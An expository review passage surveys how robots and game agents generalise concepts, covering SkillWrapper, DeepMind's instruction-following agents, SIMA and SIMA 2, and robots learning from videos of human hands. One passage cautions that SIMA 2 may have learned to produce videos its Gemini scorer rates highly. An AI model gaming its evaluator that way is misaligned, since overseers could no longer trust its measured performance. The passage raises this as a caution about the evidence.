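Vicarious soon tried the idea on real robots. *Beyond imitation* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues, 2018) represented concepts as short programs instead of trained policies. Pairs of pictures showed each concept, such as scattered objects before and a neat stack after. The system searched for a program that turned every "before" into its "after", using instructions such as attending to a colour, grabbing an object, moving the hand or imagining an object that isn't there. It also turned useful sequences into single new instructions, which made longer programs easier to find. With help from a teacher who pointed at relevant places, the system learned 535 of 546 concepts within a limit of 3 million candidate programs per search.

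Robots then carried out tasks that the system had seen only as diagrams, with different objects and backgrounds. This is a much bigger change than any in PixelWorld. But the system started with vision and a model of how objects move, and an instruction such as "grab" presumably left control of the joints to each robot's own controller. The system could also learn shortcuts. In one case, three pairs of pictures happened to fit the wrong program, and the system needed a fourth pair to find the right one.

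Shah, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Value Function Spaces*, took further the idea of using a skill's outcome as an observation. A PixelWorld agent has to run a behaviour to get its result. Their agent instead has a value function for each skill, a learned estimate of how much reward the skill would earn from the present state. If the skill earns reward only when it succeeds, this is in effect an estimate of its chance of success. The agent describes its situation by listing the estimates for all *k* of its skills:

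*Z*(*s*) = [*V*₁(*s*), *V*₂(*s*), …, *V*ₖ(*s*)].

Agents were trained in mazes with locked doors and keys, then tested without further training in mazes with a different layout. The agent that used these estimates reached the goal in 87 per cent of attempts with four rooms and 67 per cent with ten. The best results from other ways of encoding the scene were 47 and 23 per cent, while an agent trained in the new mazes managed 92 and 77 per cent. This is a zero-shot result on a new task, although the new mazes needed only skills that the agent already had. The estimates omit anything that makes no difference to those skills, such as the colour of a desk. That protects the agent from distractions, but it would be a handicap if a new task depended on one of the omitted details.

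Shah and colleagues gave their agent its skills, and each skill supplied one entry in the list. More recent systems look for concepts that explain when skills work. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained vision-language model to judge yes-or-no concepts from images, and links them to a robot's skills so that the robot can plan. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of skills and no concepts. The robot tries its skills and records which attempts succeed. If it stacks one object but fails to stack another, and its existing concepts can't distinguish the two situations, the system prompts GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to propose a concept that can. The system keeps the new concept if it helps explain the robot's attempts as a whole.

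In a simulated kitchen, *SkillWrapper* solved 74 per cent of easy problems and 40 per cent of hard ones, compared with 81 and 58 per cent for a planner with concepts written by an expert. It also recognised all ten problems that had no solution. Hay and colleagues had left this ability for future work, because they had trained changing behaviours only where success was possible. The perfect score is weak evidence of this ability on its own, because a version that explored at random also scored 100 per cent on the impossible problems. That version solved only 4 per cent of the easy problems and none of the hard ones, so it was probably failing to find plans for almost anything.

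Yang and colleagues observed that most new concepts came from situations where a skill could not start. A skill's effect usually needed a concept only if another skill depended on that effect. Spreading peanut butter was an exception. No other skill depended on it, and the system had to compare successful and failed attempts to form a concept for its effect. This dependence on skills agrees with a proof that an agent's skills fix the symbols it needs for planning. However, the robot recognises its concepts by sight, because GPT-5 judges from images whether each one holds. The system therefore combines the mastery and detection views, since the skills determine which distinctions matter and a detector then finds them.

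In PixelWorld, a behaviour returns its outcome only when it ends. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026) trained skills that generate their next movements and, together with them, predict which concepts those movements will make true. Doing both together improved the movements and the predictions in a two-dimensional pushing task. But on two simulated three-dimensional tasks, policies that generated only movements earned more reward in three of four comparisons, and separate predictors did better in two.

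The predictions are useful when something goes wrong. In one run, the planner had a robot open a door and then line up a block, and the researchers shut the door while the robot was lining up the block. The system detected that the door was no longer open, opened it again and finished the job. A real robot that had learned from demonstrations of packing four cubes could pack only the red and yellow ones on request. These goals were new, but each was part of a task that people had demonstrated in full. People still had to write down what each skill requires and what it changes before the planner could combine them.

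## Simulated agents that follow instructions, from one room to many games

A PixelWorld agent needs more training for each new task, even when it already has all the behaviours the task requires. An agent that follows written instructions might not need it, because a new instruction can combine words it already knows. If it has learned to find a helicopter and to lift a pencil, it might lift a helicopter the first time someone asks. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested this at the AI company DeepMind in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*.

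The agent acts in a simulated 3D room, which it sees in first person. It has 26 actions for moving its body, turning its head, and gripping, rotating or shifting an object. In the simplest trials the room contains two objects. To "find a helicopter", the agent must come within two metres of the helicopter and keep looking at it for five time steps without lifting it. To "lift a helicopter", it must hold the helicopter more than half a metre up for two seconds. Success earns a reward, and choosing the wrong object ends the trial without one. The agent learns both the words and the movements by reinforcement learning.

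### Lifting and putting down new objects

In each experiment, the researchers let the agent learn about every object in one way but left some objects out of a second kind of task.

| Experiment | Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Find all 43 objects, lift 31 of them | Lift the other 12 | Near perfect |
| Lifting after colour instructions | Find objects by name or colour, lift all of them by colour | Lift the same 12 by name | Near perfect |
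| Putting | Lift all 28 objects, put 18 of them on a bed or a tray | Put the other 10 on the bed or the tray | Over 90% |

These experiments all test new combinations. In the first, the agent had never lifted any of the 12 test objects. Eight were vehicles, and it had never practised lifting any vehicle, so it can't have succeeded just by treating each new object as a close copy of a familiar one. The colour experiment is an easier test of lifting, because the agent may well have already lifted a helicopter when told to "lift a green object", in which case only the phrase "lift a helicopter" was new.

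Putting an object somewhere takes more steps. The agent has to pick the right object out of three, carry it to the right piece of furniture, get it past obstacles such as the head of the bed, and lower it gently.

However, the motor problem was easy. A single grip action takes hold of any object within range, so the agent does not have to work out where to grip it. A white box appears around any object the agent could grip, and a vertical line below a lifted object helps the agent to place it. Hill and colleagues point out that the movements needed for lifting did not depend on an object's shape, and only partly on its size. Shape mattered somewhat more once the agent was holding the object. The experiments therefore show that the agent could join a known verb to a known noun, but they give little evidence about whether it could lift something that needs a different movement, as a robot has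 to when it goes from a pillow to a mug. Adolph's infants faced that harder problem with each new posture.

### The number of words in training

The agent did much worse with "not". "Find a box" meant going to the box, and "find not a box" meant going to the other object in the room. The agent practised the plain instruction with every object but the negated one with only some of them. It was then tested on negated instructions for eight objects it had not practised negating. Guessing would be right half the time.

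| Words negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The figures here come from the final version of the paper, which Hill and colleagues published in 2020. The 2019 version has the same figures for negation and for the comparison of putting tasks discussed below.

After training on six words, the agent went to the object it was supposed to avoid more often than to the other one. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned each phrase as a unit, so that "not a book" meant any of the other five training objects. That rule doesn't help with a new word. The agent had also earned rewards for going to a racket whenever the instruction contained "racket", which probably explains why it did worse than guessing. With 100 words, learning each phrase separately is harder and a general rule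 for "not" is more useful. Accuracy in training fell slightly as the number of words rose, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 60 percentage points to 13.

The putting results may show the same effect. When Hill and colleagues repeated the task in the 3D room with only three objects to practise putting, accuracy on the other objects was 0.63, compared with over 0.90 in the main experiment. The repeat was also simpler in other ways, so the number of objects may not be the only reason for the difference.

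### A view centred on the agent

Hill and colleagues used the smaller putting task to compare different worlds, so they also built a flat version of it on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent sees the whole grid from above, picks up an object by walking onto it, and puts it on the bed by walking there. As in the 3D room, the agent practises putting with three objects, and seven are held out.

| World | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, mean and standard deviation over five runs |
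|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed view from above | 0.99 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| Grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.14 |
| 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.06 |

In the second version of the grid, the agent sees only the five-by-five block of squares around itself, and the image scrolls as it moves. The training task was harder for this agent, but it generalised better. A likely reason is that the agent is always in the same place in the image. If the bed is one square to its left, the bed appears at the same point in the image wherever they are in the room. With a fixed view, the same situation looks different in every part of the grid, and the agent has to learn that all these images require the same move.

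The centred view also hides part of the room, which might have helped by forcing the agent to remember what it had seen. To check, the researchers enlarged the centred view until the whole room was always visible. Test accuracy was 0.64, so hiding part of the room was not the cause. In the fixed view, they also made the agent visible behind the object it was carrying, in case it was losing track of itself, but this did not help. The agents in PixelWorld also had a centred view, which may have made their behaviours easier to reuse in new places.

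Another experiment compared acting with looking at still pictures. One network saw a single image of two objects and an instruction such as "find a red ball", and had to answer "left" or "right". A nearly identical network controlled an agent that could walk up to the objects. On combinations of colour and shape not seen in training, the still-picture network scored 0.80 and the agent scored 1.00. The agent's advantage may come from seeing each object from many distances and angles, which Hill and colleagues compare to enlarging the training set with altered copies of its images. They did not test a passive network that received the agent's whole stream of images, so the result doesn't show that the agent needed to control its own movement. The kitten carousel was designed to provide that comparison for animals.

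Instructions could teach an agent to split the world into reusable parts, since "red ball" names a colour and a shape separately. Hill and colleagues tested this with a grid task that an agent could learn with or without words. The agent had to collect four objects of one kind and avoid four of another. Without instructions, it had to try one object and use the reward to decide what to collect next. When the researchers counted only trials in which the first choice was correct, both agents coped with new combinations of colour and shape, and their scores fell by similar amounts between training and test. Language therefore can't be the only source of generalisation, at least in this simple task.

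These results are more encouraging than some others from the same period. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of tests in a grid world because neural networks struggled to interpret new combinations of familiar words. Hill's agents also did poorly in a grid seen from above, so the results may differ partly because of the worlds used for testing.

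### Many worlds with one set of controls

Hill's agent encountered new combinations, but only within one room. DeepMind then widened the range of worlds, using the same game engine to generate a broad range of tasks automatically for its XLand project in 2021 and an adaptive agent in 2023. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the 2023 paper, studied how quickly an agent could adapt to an unfamiliar task. The generated tasks shared underlying principles, so a new task was still a variation on a familiar kind of world.

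Commercial video games vary much more, because different studios make them for different purposes. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes the next project, SIMA (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent). Google DeepMind (2024) worked with eight studios and used nine games and four research environments. In one game the player is a goat that headbutts things, and in others they dig for gold, build factories or fly between planets.

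SIMA receives the picture on the screen and an instruction, and it controls the game with a keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. It has no access to the game's internal data. The researchers trained it by imitation learning on recordings of people playing. In some recordings, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, while in others, people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Most of the instructions, such as "go to your ship" or "collect carbon", take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

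A game often makes the next step obvious. If there is a carrot on a chopping board next to a knife, an agent can guess that it should cut the carrot without reading the instruction. Agents in other games have carried their skills into new levels but pursued the wrong goal, so it matters whether SIMA does what it is told or just what players usually do. The researchers strengthened the effect of the instruction with a method called classifier-free guidance. The network scores the possible actions twice, with the instruction and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

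π(image, language) + λ[π(image, language) − π(image, ·)].

π stands for the scores the policy gives to the actions, the dot means the instruction is missing, and λ sets how much to exaggerate the instruction's effect. If an action scores the same with and without the instruction, this step doesn't raise its score. Removing the step made SIMA noticeably worse in the research environments, and an agent that never received instructions did very badly everywhere.

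### What carried over between games

Abi Raad and colleagues compared SIMA with specialists, each of which learned from the recordings of a single environment. SIMA outperformed the specialist in all seven environments they measured, by 67 per cent on average. This is good evidence that learning from other games helps, because each specialist also had the recordings for its own environment.

For a stricter test, the researchers also trained agents on all environments but one and tested them in the one left out. These agents almost always did better than the agent without instructions, and sometimes matched the specialist. Most of these tests were flawed because the researchers had already tuned the agents' vision on pictures from some of the held-out environments. Goat Simulator 3 was the exception, and the agent that had never seen that game did about as well as the specialist. But the researchers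 had relatively few recordings of the game, so its specialist was not a demanding standard.

When an agent new to a game scored about as well as a specialist, the two were usually good at different things. The new agents did well at general tasks such as "go down the hill", while the specialists did better at actions peculiar to their game. The new agents could also grab an object of a given colour, because colours look alike in different games and the left mouse button usually grabs things. Knowing how designers usually assign controls would not help a robot with a gripper. Still, the effects of the controls did vary between games, since the same key moves a goat in one and a space explorer in another.

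On a separate set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people with experience of the game and 11 per cent for the agent without instructions. The judges were strict and failed some people for doing something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship menu when the task was to recharge a mining beam.

### SIMA 2 and games it had never played

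SIMA learned the meaning of its instructions entirely from recorded play, so its vocabulary was limited to words that players had used. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) instead starts with Gemini, Google's family of models trained on text and images. The agent is a vision-language-action model that writes its key presses and mouse movements as text, which a program converts into input for the game. It can also write out some reasoning before it acts. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there.

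SIMA 2 was trained mostly on recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's original training data so that the model would keep the abilities it already had. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of recordings. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. In its training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported overall completion rates of 65 per cent for SIMA 2, 31 per cent for SIMA and 71 per cent for people.

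The SIMA Team also tried the agent in worlds it had not trained in:

| World | How the team tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 50 types of task from a benchmark called MineDojo, scored automatically | SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, SIMA of two |
| ASKA, a Viking survival game | Tasks scored automatically | SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than 10 per cent |
| The Gunk, a story-driven adventure | A person gave instructions step by step | SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes |
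| Realistic scenes from Genie 3, a world model that generates places to explore | The team observed its behaviour | SIMA 2 could walk to places and objects on request |

The agent had not played Minecraft before, but Gemini's training data presumably contained a great deal about it. The SIMA Team chose the game partly to see how far the agent could draw on that knowledge. ASKA became available to players only in June 2024, so it is a better test of how the agent handles a game the model knew little about. The trials in The Gunk and Genie 3 have no success rates, so they show what SIMA 2 can do on a good attempt but not how often it fails.

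To find out how hard the new games were, the team recruited people who played video games but had never tried these two, and gave them written instructions about the controls and main rules. On their first attempts, the players completed about 19 per cent of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team recorded only first attempts because people learned a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks. It concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time, which is a much easier standard than a person who has played for an hour would be.

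The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that SIMA 2 completed 45 to 75 per cent of tasks in the new games. That would put it well above the first-time players, but the team's own conclusion was more modest, so the figures may refer to a different set of tasks. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, and the agent because it searched badly.

### Recognising a campfire and putting one out

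SIMA struggled to find a campfire in ASKA, where campfires look different from the ones in its training. SIMA 2 looked around, noted something in the distance that might be a campfire, walked over and reported that it had found one. It already knew how to walk, so the part of the concept it carried into the new game was recognising a campfire.

Putting out a campfire was another matter. SIMA 2 learned to do that only after it had practised in ASKA. The practice used two further Gemini models and no human demonstrations:

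1. One model looks at the game and sets a task that seems achievable.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. The other model watches a video of the attempt and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

To measure improvement, the team first ran this process with a fixed list of tasks instead of having a model set them. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of the list. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. When the team let Gemini set the tasks, SIMA 2 also learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu and progressed far enough to build a shelter within an hour.

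Gemini's knowledge of what campfires look like was enough for the agent to find one. To extinguish one, the agent had to find out by trial and error what a particular action does in ASKA. The detection and mastery views would lead us to expect this difference.

The scores need some caution because the same Gemini model scored both the training attempts and the final performance. SIMA 2 may therefore have learned partly to produce videos that Gemini rates highly. The team adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences, but on only a small set of attempts. Building the shelter is stronger evidence because it is progress within the game and does not depend on Gemini's scores.

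### Mining and harvesting

Google DeepMind (2025) gave a more ambitious example when it announced SIMA 2, writing that the agent could apply its understanding of "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another. It described this ability as foundational to the kind of broad generalisation seen in human thinking. News reports repeated the example, though The Decoder reversed it, with harvesting carried over to mining.

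The SIMA Team's technical report contains no experiment on this. It groups mining, harvesting and collecting as resource gathering, one of SIMA 2's weaker categories. The tasks it lists there include mining limestone, picking berries and gathering wood. SIMA 2 had probably practised both mining and harvesting before it reached a new game, in which case it did not have to derive one from the other.

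The closest result comes from Minecraft, where SIMA 2 collected coal, cobblestone and logs. MineDojo calls such tasks "harvest" tasks, but harvesting coal in Minecraft means mining it. An agent could succeed there just by treating "harvest" as another word for "mine", which a language model can learn to do without playing any game. Success could also come from similar controls. If players collect ore in one game and berries in another by walking up to them and holding down the left mouse button, an agent that learned to do this would appear to have a general concept of gathering.

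A proper test would remove all plant harvesting from the training recordings and keep the mining. The new game would use a different control for harvesting, such as tapping a key several times. An agent that knew only the word would walk to the right plant and use the old control, while one with a more useful concept would notice that the berries were still on the bush and try something else. The researchers would also need to test a second agent, trained without mining, to see whether mining had helped.

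### Language knowledge or wider experience

SIMA 2 did better than SIMA in new games, but this comparison can't show why, because the SIMA Team replaced the underlying model, added written reasoning, introduced reinforcement learning and changed the training games somewhat. Other results better indicate what each change contributes.

Language knowledge alone is not enough to act in these environments. The team tested ordinary Gemini models, which had no gameplay training, in the ten training environments. The small model that SIMA 2 is built on succeeded in 3.2 per cent of tasks, and a larger one in 7.0 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts. Both models presumably know that one chops down a tree with an axe, but they could not turn that knowledge into suitable movements.

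For some kinds of transfer, though, Gemini's knowledge is the only plausible explanation. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data were in English. It also interprets a picture of an axe followed by a picture of a tree as a request to chop down a tree. Hill's agent could not do anything similar, because it could not interpret words that were absent from its training. Pretraining on images and text had already helped the first SIMA. A version without it did worse overall, though the difference was statistically clear in only four of the seven environments.

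Wider experience of acting also has an effect separate from that of pretraining. SIMA beat the specialists although both had the same pretrained vision. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3 and was then tested in generated natural scenes, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. It improved on most of the natural scenes, although it had not practised in any of them. The underlying model was the same before and after, so the extra practice must have caused the improvement. Gemini produced these scores too, and most of the tasks only required navigating to something.

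The most likely explanation is that the agent learns from pretraining what an instruction means and what the object it refers to looks like, and learns from playing many games how to move and act. Researchers could measure each contribution by training two agents with Gemini's pretraining and two without, one of each pair on a single game and the other on all the training games, then testing all four in ASKA. If pretraining mattered most, the pretrained agent that played one game would do nearly as well as the pretrained agent that played many.

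Such an experiment would still leave the controls unchanged. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and was open-minded about its use for robots. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes him as adding that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". The SIMA Team suggests that an agent like this might one day control a robot through a keyboard and mouse. The agent could then keep the same controls, but another system would have to turn each key press into movements of the robot's joints and handle grip, which Hill's simulated room left out.

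## Robots that learn new tasks from videos of human hands

SIMA 2 controlled every game with a keyboard and mouse, as the people in its training recordings did. A robot that learns from a person has a harder problem, because the person has a different body. Suppose a robot can already pack eggs into cartons, and its owner now wants white eggs in one carton and brown eggs in another. Filming someone's hands sorting eggs would be much easier than steering the robot through the task hundreds of times. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a robot can learn a concept like sorting by colour when only humans have demonstrated it.

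Kareer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, started with π0.5, a VLA that the company had pretrained on data from many kinds of robot and on material from the web. Earlier methods often needed people to make the human and robot bodies look or move alike, for example by using a generative model to turn the human hands in a video into robot hands. Kareer and colleagues treated the human as another kind of robot and added no special step to match it to the real ones.

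### Turning hand movements into robot actions

Videos of people contain no robot actions for a VLA to imitate, so the researchers had to construct them. Demonstrators wore a camera on the head and a smaller one on each wrist, and recorded three to five hours of each task. Software then turned the recordings into action labels:

1. It reconstructs how the head camera moved, so that it can separate the movement of the hands from the movement of the head.
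2. It locates 17 points on each hand in three dimensions.
3. From the points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger, it calculates a single position and orientation for the hand. These stand in for the position and orientation of the robot's gripper.
4. It records how they change over the next few moments, relative to where the hand is now. The robot data describe the gripper's movements in the same way.

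Annotators also described each short step in words, such as picking up a spice bottle.

The labels leave out when to open or close the gripper, because it is hard to tell from a video how far open a hand is while it holds something. The policy had to learn gripping from robot data alone. The labels are also imprecise. On three sets of test recordings, the hand tracker misplaced each joint by 25 to 49 millimetres on average.

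The researchers fine-tuned the model on equal shares of videos of people doing the new task and robot demonstrations of the most similar task in the company's data. The model learned from both to predict the next step, expressed in words, and the movement that carries it out.

### Four settings that only people had demonstrated

| Task | What the robot data covered | What only the human video covered | Without human video | With human video |
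|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | Many other homes | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Many other homes | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Rubbish and dinnerware | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Packing eggs into cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The percentages measure different things. For the spice rack and the dresser, they are the share of attempts in which the robot put every item in the right place. The table score is the share of items that went into the correct bin. The egg score is sorting accuracy, so a robot that ignored colour would get about 50 per cent, and the robot trained without human video did little better.

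Kareer and colleagues say performance nearly doubled overall, but the spice score more than doubled while the table score rose by only about a fifth. Each experiment had between 20 and 40 attempts, so the individual scores are fairly uncertain. If the dresser experiment had 20 attempts, its result would be the difference between five successes and ten.

The spice and dresser tests have the same design as Wu and colleagues' example, in which a robot works in a kitchen that its training data shows only in videos of human hands. The control policy, trained without human video, did much worse, so the new rooms differed more than slightly from homes the robot could already handle.

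### How much robot training the human videos required

To find out what made this transfer possible, the researchers repeated the experiment with six versions of the model. One had no robot pretraining. They pretrained four others on 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the combinations of scene and task in the company's data for the type of robot used in the tests. They pretrained the last on all of that data plus data from many other types of robot, the full π0.5 mixture that gave the scores above. They fine-tuned each version with and without human video.

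With no pretraining or 25 per cent, human video did not help. At 75 and 100 per cent it helped a great deal, and adding other types of robot increased the benefit again. The paper plots the scores at the lower levels instead of listing them, but it describes how they changed on each task:

| Task | Without human video, as pretraining grew | Gain from adding human video |
|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | Rose steadily | Rose sharply between 50 and 75% |
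| Dresser | Improved only with the full mixture | None up to 50%, and possibly some harm; grew from 75% onwards |
| Clearing a table | Rose steadily | Tended to rise |
| Sorting eggs | Levelled off | Kept rising |

The egg task shows the effect most clearly. According to Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), a post about the same work, the policy without human video stopped improving after about 60 per cent of the pretraining data. A robot cannot learn from practice at packing eggs that its owner wants them sorted by colour. The policy with human video kept improving as the pretraining data increased, although the videos stayed the same. More robot data had therefore made the model better at learning from people, even when that data alone no longer improved the robot's performance on the task.

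The researchers attribute this to the diversity of the pretraining data. But a model that trains on more combinations of scene and task also sees more data, and the experiment did not separate the effects of diversity and quantity. Physical Intelligence credits both. The researchers also describe a critical threshold past which transfer appears. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than for the upward trend, because there were only six levels and two of the tasks had all-or-nothing scores. A robot that has learned to put two of the three bottles on the rack still scores zero, so steady progress could look like a sudden jump.

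### Overlap between human and robot scenes

A network turns each scene into a latent representation, an internal numerical code. Kareer and colleagues compared the codes for human and robot recordings using t-SNE, a method that plots each code as a point in two dimensions, usually placing similar codes close together. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse. All the models had the same fine-tuning data, so the difference must have come from the robot pretraining.

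The researchers propose that a shared code lets the model apply what it learns from human hands to the robot. This fits the kitchen example, in which separate codes would prevent transfer, but the evidence is a correlation. Broad pretraining probably also makes a robot better at grasping objects and ignoring irrelevant details in an image, and either could improve its scores whether or not the codes overlap. This kind of plot can also distort the distances between groups. Showing that overlap causes transfer would require changing the overlap while keeping the pretraining the same.

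Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, did something similar with simulated and real robots. They too found that policies with better-aligned codes succeeded more often. When they strengthened the alignment during training, the success rate rose by about 20 per cent. Simulation and reality were still distinguishable in their best codes. Human and robot codes presumably need to stay distinguishable too, since a policy's actions have to suit the body it is controlling.

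*EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) produced overlap between human and robot codes without such broad pretraining. It trained small models on human video and on data from two robot arms with grippers. When the models learned only to imitate actions, the codes stayed separate, and adding human data often made the robot worse because it tried to copy movements it could not carry out. Training the models to predict how the scene would change as well brought the codes together and made human data useful. The best prediction target improved performance on new objects and scenes by up to four times.

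*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) found that a model's codes depended less on the body when it was trained to predict across two demonstrations of the same task rather than within a single video. Diverse pretraining is therefore one way to get a shared code, and the training objective may be another.

### Choosing the right action and carrying it out

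In a later version of their paper, Kareer and colleagues sorted the robot's failures into two types. In a reasoning failure, the robot attempted the wrong step or put something in the wrong place. In a dexterity failure, it tried to do the right thing but missed its grasp or fumbled.

| Task | Reasoning failures, without → with human video | Dexterity failures, without → with human video |
|---|---|---|
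| Spice rack | 39% → 6% | 29% → 23% |
| Dresser | 62% → 23% | 12% → 26% |
| Clearing a table | 39% → 13% | 61% → 65% |
| Sorting eggs | 52% → 50% | 43% → 15% |

On the first three tasks, human video mainly helped the robot choose what to do. Dexterity failures became more common on the dresser, but not necessarily because the robot became clumsier. Without human video, it tended to make a wrong choice early and fail, so it had fewer chances to drop anything. On the egg task, by contrast, the robot placed eggs more carefully, while reasoning failures hardly changed even though sorting accuracy rose. With 12 eggs to sort, a robot can become much more accurate and still misplace at least one in many of its attempts.

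For the spice rack and the dresser, the model first writes the next step in words and then generates a movement. Using human video to train either stage alone worked less well than using it to train both. When only the writing stage was trained on human video, the movement stage followed instructions incorrectly. For example, when the instruction was to pick up a spice bottle, the robot would reach for one that was already on the tray. When only the movement stage was trained on human video, the writing stage kept outputting the instruction to pick up a bottle long after the robot had picked it up.

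The model did not write out steps when it cleared the table or sorted eggs, so the human video must have affected its movements directly. It may still have learned mostly choices from the video, because a movement towards the left-hand carton is also a choice of carton.

The later version of the paper adds a more dexterous task, in which the robot sorts tools into two compartments of a toolbox and latches the lids. Human video raised performance by 59 percentage points. The robot data already included the individual movements, but only the human videos showed them combined for this task. Hill's simulated agent combined familiar verbs and nouns in a similar way.

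Human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the test robot for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser. It was much less useful for clearing the table, where the score was 25 per cent with human data alone and 65 per cent with data from the test robot. Data from a different robot arm also helped with the table, but less than data from the test robot did, so human video seems to be about as useful as data from another unfamiliar robot.

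### Pretraining on 20,000 hours of human video

Kareer and colleagues used 14 hours of human video for their four tasks. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the chip company NVIDIA, used 20,854 hours as its main pretraining data. These videos cover 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks, from folding clothes to repairing electronics.

The labels are also more detailed. They record the movements of the wrist and fingers, which software converts into angles for the 22 joints of a particular robot hand. If the robot can't reach one of these angles, the software finds the closest posture that the robot can adopt.

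The researchers trained the model in three stages. After pretraining it on human data, they trained it on a smaller "mid-training" set, which contained about 50 hours of human data and only four hours of robot data. In this set, people and a robot did 344 kinds of tabletop task in similar scenes with the same camera arrangement. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on robot demonstrations of each test task, usually 100 per task. The tests included separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe.

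To measure the effect of more human video, Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on five amounts, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. They measured the loss, here the average squared error in predicting hand and wrist movements, on human videos that they had kept out of training. It followed a simple formula almost exactly:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(*D*).

*L* is the loss and *D* is the amount of data. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The paper gives *D* in hours, but the loss would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. With *D* in thousands of hours, the loss falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. The trend can't continue forever, because the loss would reach zero at about three million hours.

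Robots also performed better as the loss on human videos fell. For models trained without the mid-training stage, the average score for completing the robot tasks rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores include partial credit, so 0.71 does not mean that the robot finished 71 per cent of its attempts.

The matched data mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. With one robot demonstration of folding a shirt and 100 human ones, the model succeeded 88 per cent of the time. It succeeded at unscrewing water bottles 55 per cent of the time, with the same numbers of demonstrations for each of three bottles. Models that skipped either the human pretraining or the mid-training failed. The shirt task was not completely new, however, since NVIDIA's web page about the project, *EgoScale* (2026), pairs it with towel folding from the mid-training data.

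The pretraining also helped a robot with a very different hand, with three fingers and seven joints. Success on its two tasks rose by more than 30 percentage points compared with training without the human videos. This robot needed some data of its own in the mid-training stage and a small extra network to translate the shared code into commands for its joints.

### Whether the two studies agree

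Both studies found that a model with wide enough experience can learn from human movements, but still needs some robot data to turn what it has learned into action. Kareer and colleagues increased the robot pretraining and kept the human video the same, while Zheng and colleagues increased the human video and used little robot data. The success of the second approach suggests that diverse robot pretraining is not essential, because very diverse human pretraining can have a similar effect.

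The experiments also tested different kinds of transfer. The egg videos had to supply a concept that was missing from the robot data. In the NVIDIA experiments, there was always at least one robot demonstration of the task, and usually 100, so human video made a known task easier to learn. The shirt test came closest to needing a new concept from human video, but human pretraining was not enough without the matched data.

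Comparisons using equal hours of data support the idea that human video can replace much of the robot data used in pretraining. *HumanScale* (2026) pretrained models on either human video or robot data, then fine-tuned them on the same robot demonstrations. The models pretrained on human video predicted the robot's actions more accurately, especially on tasks left out of fine-tuning. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also measured task completion, using the RoboTwin benchmark. In new scenes, models pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video succeeded in 52.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 45.6 per cent for models pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human video gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot data. Human video is recorded in many more places than robot data, and this variety may make up for the difference between human and robot bodies.

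### Movements that a gripper cannot copy

A person can rub one card off a deck or roll a bottle cap between their fingertips. A gripper with two flat jaws can't do either in the same way, and the labels Kareer and colleagues used don't record individual fingers. Their robot already had the basic movements for its tasks, so the results show that people can teach a robot where objects go and what order to do the steps in, but not that they can teach it a new way of handling an object. Kareer and colleagues list the transfer of dexterity as future work.

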